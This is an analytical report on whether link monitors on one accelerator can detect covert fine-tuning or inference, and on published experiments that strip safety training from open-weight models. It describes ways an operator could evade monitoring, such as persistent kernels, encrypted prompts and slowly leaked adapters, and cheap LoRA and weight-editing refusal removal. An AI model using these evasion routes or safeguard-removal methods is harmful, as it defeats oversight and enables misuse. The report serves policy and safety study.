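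Blink, by Siavashi and colleagues, goes further by running a kernel that never ends. The kernel picks up requests, groups them, manages the KV cache and writes tokens without the host processor. Requests arrive through a programmable network card, which writes them directly into the accelerator's memory. In steady operation, a monitor has no per-token commands to read. The design does suit a monitor in the network card, because requests and answers have to pass through that card, but an operator with something to hide could feed the same kind of kernel from the host.

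These researchers were trying to improve performance, not to evade monitoring. Blink raised the rate of token generation by up to 2.1 times compared with standard software. A monitor that inspected commands might make such methods even more attractive by delaying each command. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's encrypted mode adds about 12 microseconds to each submission. This made each step 2.4 times as long in a test program that imitated a language model with 181 launches per step. When they recorded the same step as one graph, it took only 4 percent longer. An interlock that delayed each command by 12 microseconds would presumably have the same effect, and operators would respond by sending fewer and less informative commands.

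### One LoRA job, step by step

Suppose the operator fine-tunes the same model with rank-16 LoRA on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. The job begins with the same 141 GB load, so at this point its link traffic is indistinguishable from that of inference.

The training text has 5 million tokens, so it takes 20 MB, or perhaps two or three times as much if the software also sends the target tokens and a mask that marks which ones count. The software can send the text all at once or in 16 KB batches of 4,096 tokens.

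Each batch keeps the chip busy for much longer than a step of inference does. For every token, the chip does about two operations per parameter in the forward pass, two in recomputing it and two in the backward pass. For 4,096 tokens and 70.6 billion parameters, this comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second takes 1.7 seconds per batch and about 35 minutes for all 10,000 examples.

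During those 35 minutes the host sends commands for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of the LoRA matrices. If these take 5,000 launches per batch at 340 bytes each, the commands come to about 1 MB a second, somewhat less than in the inference job. The corrections stay in HBM, though the host may read back a single number after each batch, the model's current error.

When fine-tuning ends, the 0.4 GB adapter leaves in about 7 milliseconds. This burst is conspicuous next to 4-byte tokens, and a monitor covering every path could flag it if set to detect such bursts. But a month of answers to one user at 57 tokens a second takes about 0.6 GB, so an operator could hide the adapter in a similar volume of traffic by sending it slowly. The operator could also keep the adapter in HBM and immediately start answering questions with the fine-tuned model, in which case the adapter never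 crosses the links.

### Jobs that do not fit

The links carry far more data when the model is too large for the package. Two H100s with 80 GB each can hold the 141 GB of weights with little room to spare. The usual way to divide the work gives each chip half of every large matrix. Each chip computes partial results, which the two must add together twice in every layer. Each partial result has 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes, or 16 KB. With 80 layers and two additions per layer, each chip sends the other about 2.6 MB per token, more than 600,000 times the size of the token's identifier. For the 2,000-token question, each chip sends more than 5 GB before the first word of the answer appears.

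Splitting a model across two chips doesn't necessarily make the links busy. The operator can keep traffic much lower by putting the first 40 layers on one chip and the last 40 on the other, so that only the output of layer 40 crosses between them, at 16 KB per token. This is slower for a single user because each chip waits while the other works, but a patient operator might not mind.

Suppose instead that the operator has only one H100 and keeps the rest of the model in the host's main memory. More than 60 GB of weights then have to cross PCIe for every step, which takes about a second at 64 GB a second. The link is full the whole time, even if the operator answers many users in the same step to get more tokens out of it.

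*PipeLLM* (2024) reports that encrypting the link cut tokens per second by up to 88.2 percent when OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, ran on an H100 with 80 GB. A job that slows down this much when its link gets slower is spending most of its time transferring data over the link.

The table compares these arrangements for one user and the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Arrangement | Link | Traffic per token |
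|---|---|---|
| One 288 GB package | PCIe | 4 bytes, plus about 63 KB of commands |
| Two 80 GB packages, half of the layers each | NVLink or PCIe | 16 KB, plus commands |
| Two 80 GB packages, half of every matrix each | NVLink | 2.6 MB each way, plus commands |
| One 80 GB package and the host's memory | PCIe | more than 60 GB |

Memory capacity largely determines whether a job appears in the first row or the last. The operator could move the same H100 to the first row by quantising the model to 4 bits.

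The KV cache has to fit as well. *PipeLLM* notes that serving software may move data to the host even when the weights fit. If too many people use the 70-billion-parameter model at once, the software may move a conversation's cache to the host's memory and bring it back later. At 2,048 tokens, one conversation's cache takes about 670 MB. A small covert job can limit its number of conversations, so a busy commercial service on the same hardware may produce much more link traffic.

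### Measurements of the host link

Most of the figures above are calculated, because direct measurements of PCIe traffic for these workloads are hard to find. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read the PCIe send and receive rates of nine models of Nvidia chip once a second, along with seven other quantities. Their 1,404 runs include 264 of language-model inference and 42 of LoRA fine-tuning, which would make a useful comparison, but they used the rates as inputs to a classifier and do not report the values. At one reading a second, the 2.2-second weight load would show up in two or three readings, but the 7-millisecond transfer of an adapter off the accelerator could easily fall between two.

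Better evidence comes indirectly from tests of Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which protects customers' data from whoever runs the server. In this mode, the hardware encrypts all commands, kernels and data that cross PCIe, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Encryption slows the link but barely affects the arithmetic inside the chip, so a job that hardly slows down can't be sending much over the link.

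In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the encrypted mode slowed most ordinary language-model queries on an H100 by less than 7 percent, with almost no slowdown for larger models and longer texts. This fits the step-by-step account, because a larger model spends longer inside the package for each small exchange with the host. Asad and Grunseid ran a 72-billion-parameter model, quantised to fit on a single B200, with software adapted to the encrypted mode. With 1 to 32 simultaneous users, the slowdown was at most 0.6 percent.

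The measurements also give a rough upper limit on the traffic. Encryption took up 0.5 percent of the processor's time in the test with the 9-billion-parameter model, and 9 percent in a test that copied data in 64 KB blocks at 1.86 GB a second. If the two percentages are comparable, at most about 100 MB of encrypted data crossed the link each second while the model ran, or about 0.2 percent of what the link could carry unencrypted.

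A large slowdown, however, doesn't show that a job is sending a lot of data. With unadapted software and 64 simultaneous users, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 39 percent of its speed in the same encrypted mode. The slowdown came from sending out the tokens, which take 4 bytes per user, or 256 bytes per step. Normally the chip starts the next step while the host collects them, but the encrypted mode made the chip wait. The loss disappeared once the software let the chip work during collection again.

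This may explain why two studies of the H100 seem to disagree. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured throughput 11.5 to 21 percent higher without encryption on a single GPU, a larger effect than Zhu and Yin's group found. The gap was wider for the larger of their two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B. But that model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so its steps are short and a fixed delay takes up a larger share of each one. Wang and colleagues did not measure PCIe traffic and do not claim to know the cause. Delays like those Asad and Grunseid describe would be enough to produce such a gap without any bulk data on the link.

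Encryption slows jobs that move bulk data over the link. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) switched a single H100 repeatedly between several models. The GPU completed 45 to 70 percent more work without encryption, mainly because encryption slowed the loading of a model at each switch. Asad and Grunseid measured a loading speed of 3.5 GB a second with encryption. At that speed, the 141 GB model would take 40 seconds to load instead of 2.7.

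The same pattern appears between chips, where Blackwell accelerators can also encrypt NVLink. With encryption on, Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model about 1.5 percent slower on four B200s and about 3 percent slower on eight. Training on eight was 10 to 13 percent slower, and they attribute all of that slowdown to traffic between the chips. LoRA on one chip has no such traffic, but none of these studies measured that case, so the account of the LoRA job still rests on calculation.

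### What commands reveal about a job

Commands can reveal a great deal about a model. In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues showed how someone with access to a computer's PCIe link could steal a model from it. They attached a commercial protocol analyser to the link and recorded the traffic while the accelerator classified one image. The traffic did not include layer types, because the host's software had already processed them. But each type of layer uses its own kernel, so they first ran known models to build a database matching kernels to layers. With it they reconstructed three image models completely, including every weight, in 5 to 17 minutes each. The copies were as accurate as the originals.

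A monitor with access to unencrypted commands could try the same on a language model. The kernels and their input sizes would indicate the number of layers, the width of the model and the number of tokens in a batch. They should also distinguish training from inference, since a backward pass and an optimiser need kernels that inference doesn't use. This would be valuable to an inspector who only needs to know whether a chip declared for inference is really doing inference.

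A real monitor may do worse, because these image models were small, ran on consumer cards, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Only 1 to 2 percent of the recorded packets were useful. If an operator merged the whole model into one custom kernel, the resulting program would match nothing in the monitor's database. The monitor would still have a copy and could flag it as unfamiliar, but somebody would have to work out what it does.

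The commands reveal little about a workload's purpose, even if a monitor can read them perfectly. Fine-tuning a model to write malware uses the same kernels as fine-tuning it to repair bugs, and the batch sizes and adapter shapes can also be the same. A chemistry question and a cooking question of equal length produce practically the same commands. The text that distinguishes them does cross the link, in small amounts, as token numbers that anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn back into words. The operator can prevent this by encrypting the text before it reaches the link and using a short kernel to decrypt it inside the package. A monitor would then need the key to read the text.

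## Fine-tuning experiments on one accelerator

The commands for a malicious fine-tuning job look like those for a harmless one, so it matters how much damage someone can do with one accelerator in a few hours. Researchers have tested this by trying to make open-weight models more dangerous.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that refuses may still know the answer. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals for a few dollars without teaching the model anything. It can also add knowledge or skill that the model lacked, though with more mixed results. Restoring biological knowledge that developers had kept out of small models cost less than $100, but OpenAI barely improved a larger model's hacking skills in an experiment that assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend.

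### Removing refusals

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it in 2023, and Meta had put a lot of work into the safety training of its chat version. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA to undo that training on one GPU for less than $200, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. With the model stored in 8 bits per parameter, the job took 70 to 80 GB of memory, so it just fits in an 80 GB package.

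They counted refusals before and after fine-tuning. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 79 percent and the modified model refused four requests. On a public set of 520, the modified model refused five. Its scores on two general benchmarks rose by about one percentage point, so the fine-tuning had not made it noticeably less capable.

The cost fell quickly. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) repeated the exercise on Meta's next generation of models. With standard quantised LoRA on a single GPU, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took 5 minutes and cost less than 50 cents, while the 70-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods reduced these times to 1 minute and 30 minutes. The smaller model could also be fine-tuned in half an hour on a free Google Colab GPU. Volkov measured how many harmful prompts the models tried to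 answer, and also found that their scores on exam-style tests hardly fell.

Such a run produces an adapter of less than 100 MB, which crosses a PCIe link in under 2 milliseconds. Anyone with a copy of the original model can attach the adapter, so only one person has to do the fine-tuning. An inspector who looks only for training would miss everyone else who uses the modified model.

Harmless jobs take about as long as Volkov's. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes an entry in a research competition on detecting evasive answers in politics. Fine-tuning models of up to 32 billion parameters took less than 18 minutes on one H100 with 80 GB. An inspector who knew only the model's size and the run's length would have trouble telling the two jobs apart.

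*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested many more models and attacks than earlier work, with 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters and nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74 with little loss of general ability. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a customer can do some of this damage by accident.

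Larger models were no safer after harmful LoRA fine-tuning. Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues ran their experiments on a cluster and tried 30 configurations for each attack on the larger models, but both larger models fit in one H100 with quantised LoRA. If each attempt took as long as Volkov's, one GPU could try all 30 in about 15 hours.

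Volkov also tested a method that needs no training. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the difference associated with refusing, and removes it from the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that such methods work against models whose developers had specifically protected them from fine-tuning, because the models still contain the harmful knowledge.

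A link monitor that reads commands and looks for the backward pass as a sign of training could miss a method that only runs the model and edits its weights. Such a method has no backward pass, so its commands would look much more like inference.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Some simulate attacks while training the model and adjust the weights so the attacks work less well. Others try to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful topics.

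These defences perform much better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for several hundred steps. A step is one update of the weights. At the 1.7 seconds per step calculated earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, 500 steps take 14 minutes.

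Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters, and none withstood their full set of attacks. They also tested models that other researchers had already protected. One, protected with a method called TAR, had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model. But it answered only 18 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, down from about 45 percent. Most of the drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. The protected model was therefore less harmful partly because it was less capable in general.

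Some defences did work against a much weaker attack that used fewer steps and very little harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one of them, Booster, it lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could be worthwhile against accidents, or where a company fine-tunes models for its customers and can limit what those customers do. They are little help against someone who has the weights and can train for longer.

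### What refusal rates leave out

A low refusal rate shows that a model tries to answer. As Volkov points out, the answer could be gibberish.

When Hossain and colleagues maximised the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B without any other constraint, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent. Its harmfulness score was very high, but it had lost much of the ability that would make it useful to an attacker. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its original accuracy.

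Lermen and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 harmful requests in the public set they used were slight variations on a single question, and that the set included little about large-scale risks. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reports in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio tracks models from ten developers, who may change their safeguards after release. A downloaded copy in HBM changes only if its operator changes it, but a single test still covers only a sample of its answers.

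One way to improve the measure is to include what the model knows. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, 2025) multiplies the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by the share of dangerous biology requests it complies with. A model that gets 70 percent of the questions right and complies with 90 percent of the requests would score 0.63. The safety gap is how much this score changes when someone removes the safeguards.

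For Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with size. Larger models contained more knowledge, and removing their refusals made it accessible. This suggests that the same cheap attack becomes more harmful as models improve, even if refusal rates appear the same. Dombrowski and colleagues tested their training software, which can spread a job over several GPUs, on models of up to 70 billion parameters. By the earlier arithmetic, quantised LoRA on the 405-billion-parameter model would need about 247 GB before activations, so it might just fit in a 288 GB package if the texts are short.

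Even this combined score is a rough guide to real harm. The biology test, WMDP-Bio, has four answers to each question, so random guessing gets 25 percent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent. Making a pathogen also requires obtaining materials and doing laboratory work that no multiple-choice test covers.

### Trying to add skill

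*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious published attempt to increase a model's dangerous abilities. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. Its researchers used the company's own reinforcement learning system to remove the model's refusals and then train separate versions for biology and for hacking.

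Wallace and colleagues ran their experiment on more than one accelerator and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. At $4 per H100-hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours, or more than 28 years on a single H100. The model's weights fit in one H100 if stored in about 4 bits each, so time rather than memory is the obstacle to running the experiment on one accelerator.

Refusals fell to nearly zero, as in the cheaper experiments. Scores on several biology tests rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use a web browser. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of four internal biology tests, by a single point, and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although the training had targeted this skill.

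Hacking ability improved even less. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. The problems were mostly general, such as using time poorly and giving up too early on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, but none added more than four percentage points.

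OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but SecureBio's external biology tests also found the fine-tuned model about as good as o3. They put it three to five points ahead of a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

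The results are evidence that fine-tuning can't easily give a model skills far beyond its starting point. But gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so there may have been few easy gains left. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that more varied data or better tools might have achieved more. The study is also weak evidence about newer models that start from a higher level. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

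### Restoring knowledge that developers filtered out

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing documents on hazardous topics from its training data, so that an attacker who removes the model's refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. This also makes a good experiment on adding knowledge, because researchers can train one model with the documents and one without, then measure how much fine-tuning the second needs to match the first.

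O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents, and they detected no loss of general ability. They then fine-tuned the models on texts related to biological threats for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with other defences. They also still lacked the filtered knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly undid the main rival defence.

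However, a safeguard that resists fine-tuning for 10,000 steps does not make an attack expensive. Four runs of that length took about 17 hours on two H200s. From these figures, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard takes one full fine-tuning run of nearly 10 H200-hours, at a cost of about $50. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to use it.

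The experiment used two accelerators, but one would have been enough. Full fine-tuning of the 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 110 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and an H200 has 141 GB. Over ten hours, the training text would cross the link at an average of about 34 KB a second. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so an operator would have to move about 14 GB to take the result elsewhere, which is much more conspicuous than moving an adapter. An operator who used the model in the same package wouldn't have to move it.

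Attackers may not need to restore the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a defence that disrupts the processing of such topics stopped this, but no combination of defences resisted fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Supplying documents may help attackers only modestly, because someone who can find the right document could also read it themselves.

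Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction.

### Biological sequence models

Some of the most worrying models, including protein and genome models, are much smaller than chatbots. They learn from biological sequences instead of text, and researchers use them to predict how mutations affect a protein or to design new proteins. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes justified releasing such models openly by citing data filtering.

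Evo 2 is a genome model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses its 7-billion-parameter version as a test case for this reason, and tests its predictions and internal representations before and after fine-tuning. According to Maiwald and colleagues, earlier work had already improved some of Evo 2's hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes. But without a version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back.

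Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own protein models, with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing the viral data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, but predictions for other proteins were largely unaffected. Both the damage and the cost of repairing it grew with model size. Even at 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning restored the viral predictions in 12 to 20 H100-hours, for $47 to $79. This took less than half a percent of the computation used to train the model.

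The experiments ran on a British supercomputer, and the hours are calculated from the number of operations. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model needs 48 GB before activations, so the job fits on one H100, an accelerator from 2022, and would finish within a day.

It's less clear what this means for the risk of a biological attack. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, and Maiwald and colleagues say no benchmark exists for translating such scores into an ability to cause harm. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and most of the performance lost to filtering was in one family of viruses. Still, the result makes it hard to rely on filtering alone when the removed data is public, as most viral protein sequences are.

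The table compares the main experiments. The last column shows whether each job could run in one package, based on the earlier memory arithmetic rather than the hardware the researchers used.

| Experiment | Largest model | Hardware used | Time or cost | Measure | Fits in one package? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 70 billion | one GPU | under $200 | refusals | yes |
| Volkov | 70 billion | one GPU | 30 minutes | attempts to answer harmful prompts | yes |
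| Hossain and colleagues | 70 billion | cluster | 30 configurations tried | harmfulness score, with a limit on lost ability | yes, with quantised LoRA |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | 405 billion | software supports several GPUs | not given | biology accuracy × compliance | up to 70 billion easily; 405 billion only just |
| Wallace and colleagues | about 120 billion | OpenAI's internal training system | assumes at least $1 million | biology and hacking tests | weights yes, but training would take decades |
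| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | two H200s | 17 hours for four runs | knowledge related to biological threats | yes, in one H200 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | supercomputer | 12 to 20 H100-hours | predictions about viral proteins | yes |

### Withholding the weights

All of these attacks require the attacker to have the model's weights. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous, but it can do neither once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues note that users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from one website, and OpenAI has no way to recall those copies.

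A developer could also choose an option between full release and none, such as publishing most of a model's layers and keeping the rest on its own server. The model could then not run entirely inside one package, because every token would require a round trip to the developer. This would also make the model slower, and an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when both the model and its hidden part are small, but that the difficulty for large models is not well understood. Another option is to lock a model to certified hardware, but this would need specialised secure chips, and Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche applications.

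Keeping a biological model's weights private may not stop an attacker from obtaining a similar model. These models are small, and their developers often publish papers that describe how they work. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test, developed with SecureBio, of whether AI agents can reproduce such a model from limited public information. If they can, an attacker with the necessary data and computing power could train a similar model without the original weights.

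## What models that fit in one package can do, and recorded misuse

Most attackers do not need to rebuild a model, because developers keep publishing strong ones. The harm someone can do with one accelerator therefore depends largely on which of these models fit in its memory. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is far too large for any single package. But the best models that fit in 288 GB are close to the level the leading closed models had reached by June 2026. There is much less evidence on how much such models help someone do harm, and very little on which chips offenders use.

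### The strongest open models and their size

The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks open models by size in three lists: *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. The scores come from its Progress Index, which combines many tests through item response theory. This statistical method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, so that models can share a scale even if they took different tests. Only differences on such a scale mean much, since its zero point is arbitrary. For comparison, the best public closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on 3 December according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

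The table gives the size of each model's weights at about 4 bits per parameter, except for the two smallest models, which fit in 80 GB at their full 16 bits. Sizes marked "est." assume 0.61 bytes per parameter, the ratio for an actual 4-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash. This is a little more than the 0.56 bytes used earlier because people who quantise a model usually leave its most sensitive parts in 16 bits.

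| Model | Score | Total parameters | Weights | Smallest package that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | 2.8 trillion | 1,700 GB (est.) | none |
| Tencent Hy4 | 327 | 774 billion | 470 GB (est.) | none |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 324 | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 511 GB | none, or 432 GB with the tables in the host |
| GLM-5.3 | 323 | 753 billion | 460 GB (est.) | none |
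| Ling 3.1 Flash | 322 | 560 billion | 340 GB (est.) | 432 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320 | 180 billion | 133 GB | 141 GB, barely |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 319 | 320 billion | 194 GB | 288 GB |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 318 | 428 billion | 260 GB (est.) | 288 GB |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 306 | 33 billion | 66 GB | 80 GB |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 303 | 27 billion | 54 GB | 80 GB |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 284 | 120 billion | 73 GB (est.) | 80 GB, barely |
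| gpt-oss-120b | 240 | 117 billion | 65 GB | 80 GB |

Size is a poor guide to ability. Alibaba's largest open model has 2.4 trillion parameters and scores 318, slightly less than its own Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is 13 times smaller. Nanbeige4.3-33B outscores every model between 40 and 150 billion parameters, so it is the best choice for an 80 GB H100. At 4 bits it takes about 18 GB, less than half of what the H100 could hold, and also fits on a high-end gaming card.

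More memory therefore helps less than one might expect. An operator gains 14 points by moving from 80 GB to a package that holds Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but only about two more by moving from 288 to 432 GB. The next big improvement would come from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which would need at least four of the largest packages on sale.

Almost all of these models are Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counted more than 20 open-weight models from Chinese companies that would have outranked the best Western one if Meta and the start-up Reflection had not released new models in October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which scores 323 and has about 1.1 trillion parameters, too many for one package. A policy of withholding weights would make little difference unless it included the Chinese companies.

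### Published sizes and what fits in practice

Developers' headline parameter counts can understate the memory a model needs. Alibaba describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a 125-billion-parameter model, but SemiAnalysis points out that this leaves out a 51-billion-parameter table and a 4-billion-parameter component that drafts several tokens ahead. The model takes 360 GB at 16 bits, according to RadixArk (2026), a developer that published a 4-bit version. Nvidia (2026) made another that is about 2.7 times smaller than the original, or about 133 GB.

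An H200, with 141 GB, has just enough room for the 4-bit version, but its owner would have to convert the weights to 4-bit integers because Nvidia used a floating-point format. The 8-bit version needs about 180 GB, so it fits on an H200 only if the owner moves the 51 GB table out of the package. A B200 or B300 can hold the 4-bit version without the conversion.

GLM-5.3-Flash shrinks even more, from 598.5 to 181 GiB (about 643 to 194 GB), in the volunteer version described in LibertAI's *GLM-5.3-Flash · NVFP4*. That version quantises only the experts, which hold 97 percent of the parameters.

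This compression barely changes scores on ordinary tests. Nvidia compared its own 4-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash with the 16-bit original. Accuracy went from 92.2 to 92.1 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 82.6 to 83.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were similar, though that comparison was with the 8-bit version. Nvidia has an interest in showing that its format works, but a large loss would be hard to hide because anyone can download both versions and repeat the tests.

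The memory needed for long conversations has fallen as well. Only 12 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's 48 layers keep an ordinary KV cache, each with 2 KV heads and a head dimension of 256. By the earlier formula, a token takes 2 × 12 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 24,576 bytes, one thirteenth of what the 70-billion-parameter example needed. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, gives just 890 bytes per token, so a million-token prompt takes under 1 GB. Whether a job fits on such models depends almost entirely on the size of the weights.

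### Lookup tables and the edge of the package

The Qwen model and the DeepSeek model both contain a new kind of component that makes it harder to tell which jobs fit in one package: a huge table indexed by short sequences of tokens. When the model processes a familiar two- or three-word phrase, it fetches that phrase's entry and adds it to its working data. The table takes a lot of memory, but the chip reads only a few rows per token.

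The table can therefore sit in the host's main memory without slowing the model much. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash as a model with 552 billion parameters, and its lookup tables add 196 billion more. vLLM's guide recommends keeping these tables on the host for several types of accelerator. This reduces the weights on the accelerator from 511 GB to about 314 GB, which fits in an MI455X.

This would produce very little traffic on the links. Each row of DeepSeek's tables has 256 one-byte numbers, and two layers look up sequences of two, three and four tokens. If the model fetches one row for each length, that is 2 × 3 × 256 = 1,536 bytes per token, but it may fetch several. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one two-token and one three-token entry would be about 5 KB. Both figures are well below the roughly 63 KB of commands per token that ordinary serving software sends.

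So an operator can run a model about 60 percent larger than the part stored in the package and still leave the link almost empty. But the text determines which rows the chip fetches, and the tables are public. A monitor that recorded the rows could in principle match them to the tables and guess the phrases, even if the operator had encrypted the questions and answers. Nobody seems to have tried this.

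### How far behind the frontier

The research group Epoch AI has published two estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones. In 2025, it looked at models small enough for one gaming card. It calculated the largest model that would fit at 4 bits, about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then drew one trend line through the scores of the best models within those limits and another through those of the frontier models, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

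The gap was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a little over 7 months on each of two knowledge exams, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The often-quoted range of 6 to 12 months comes from these results.

The second estimate, which covers open-weight models of any size, is a lag of about four months. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards made this estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, another scale that combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported it at the start of June. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

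The result depends heavily on the definition of "significantly". Emberson and Edwards resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples, which gives open models the benefit of the doubt. According to Epoch AI, the average lag would have been six months if they had required the open model's central estimate to be higher.

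Six months is also the lower end of the range for gaming cards. The two studies use different methods and periods, so they don't give a conclusive answer, but they suggest that fitting a model into a small memory adds a shorter delay than comparing "four" with "6 to 12" months implies.

A single data-centre package should fall in between, and Raschka's method allows a rough estimate. He finds the first day on which a public closed model matched an open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind (he gives it 337 points, four fewer than Artificial Analysis lists). Amazon's Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind, because Claude Fable 5 had reached that score in June.

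Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores three points less than Ergo, so it must also have been at least 177 days behind. The same holds for the other models in the table that fit entirely in 288 or 432 GB. A reasonable estimate of the lag for a large current package is therefore six months or somewhat more, about twice that of the best open model on the same day.

Such snapshots vary a lot with their date. The lag grows daily until a better model comes out, and when Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was released in August, the same calculation would have given a lag of at least two to three months. In September, on a different index, Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3-Flash as the third-strongest open model of any size, with 42 points against 53 for the two leading closed models. An operator limited to one 288 GB package could then run a model nearly as strong as the best open model of any size.

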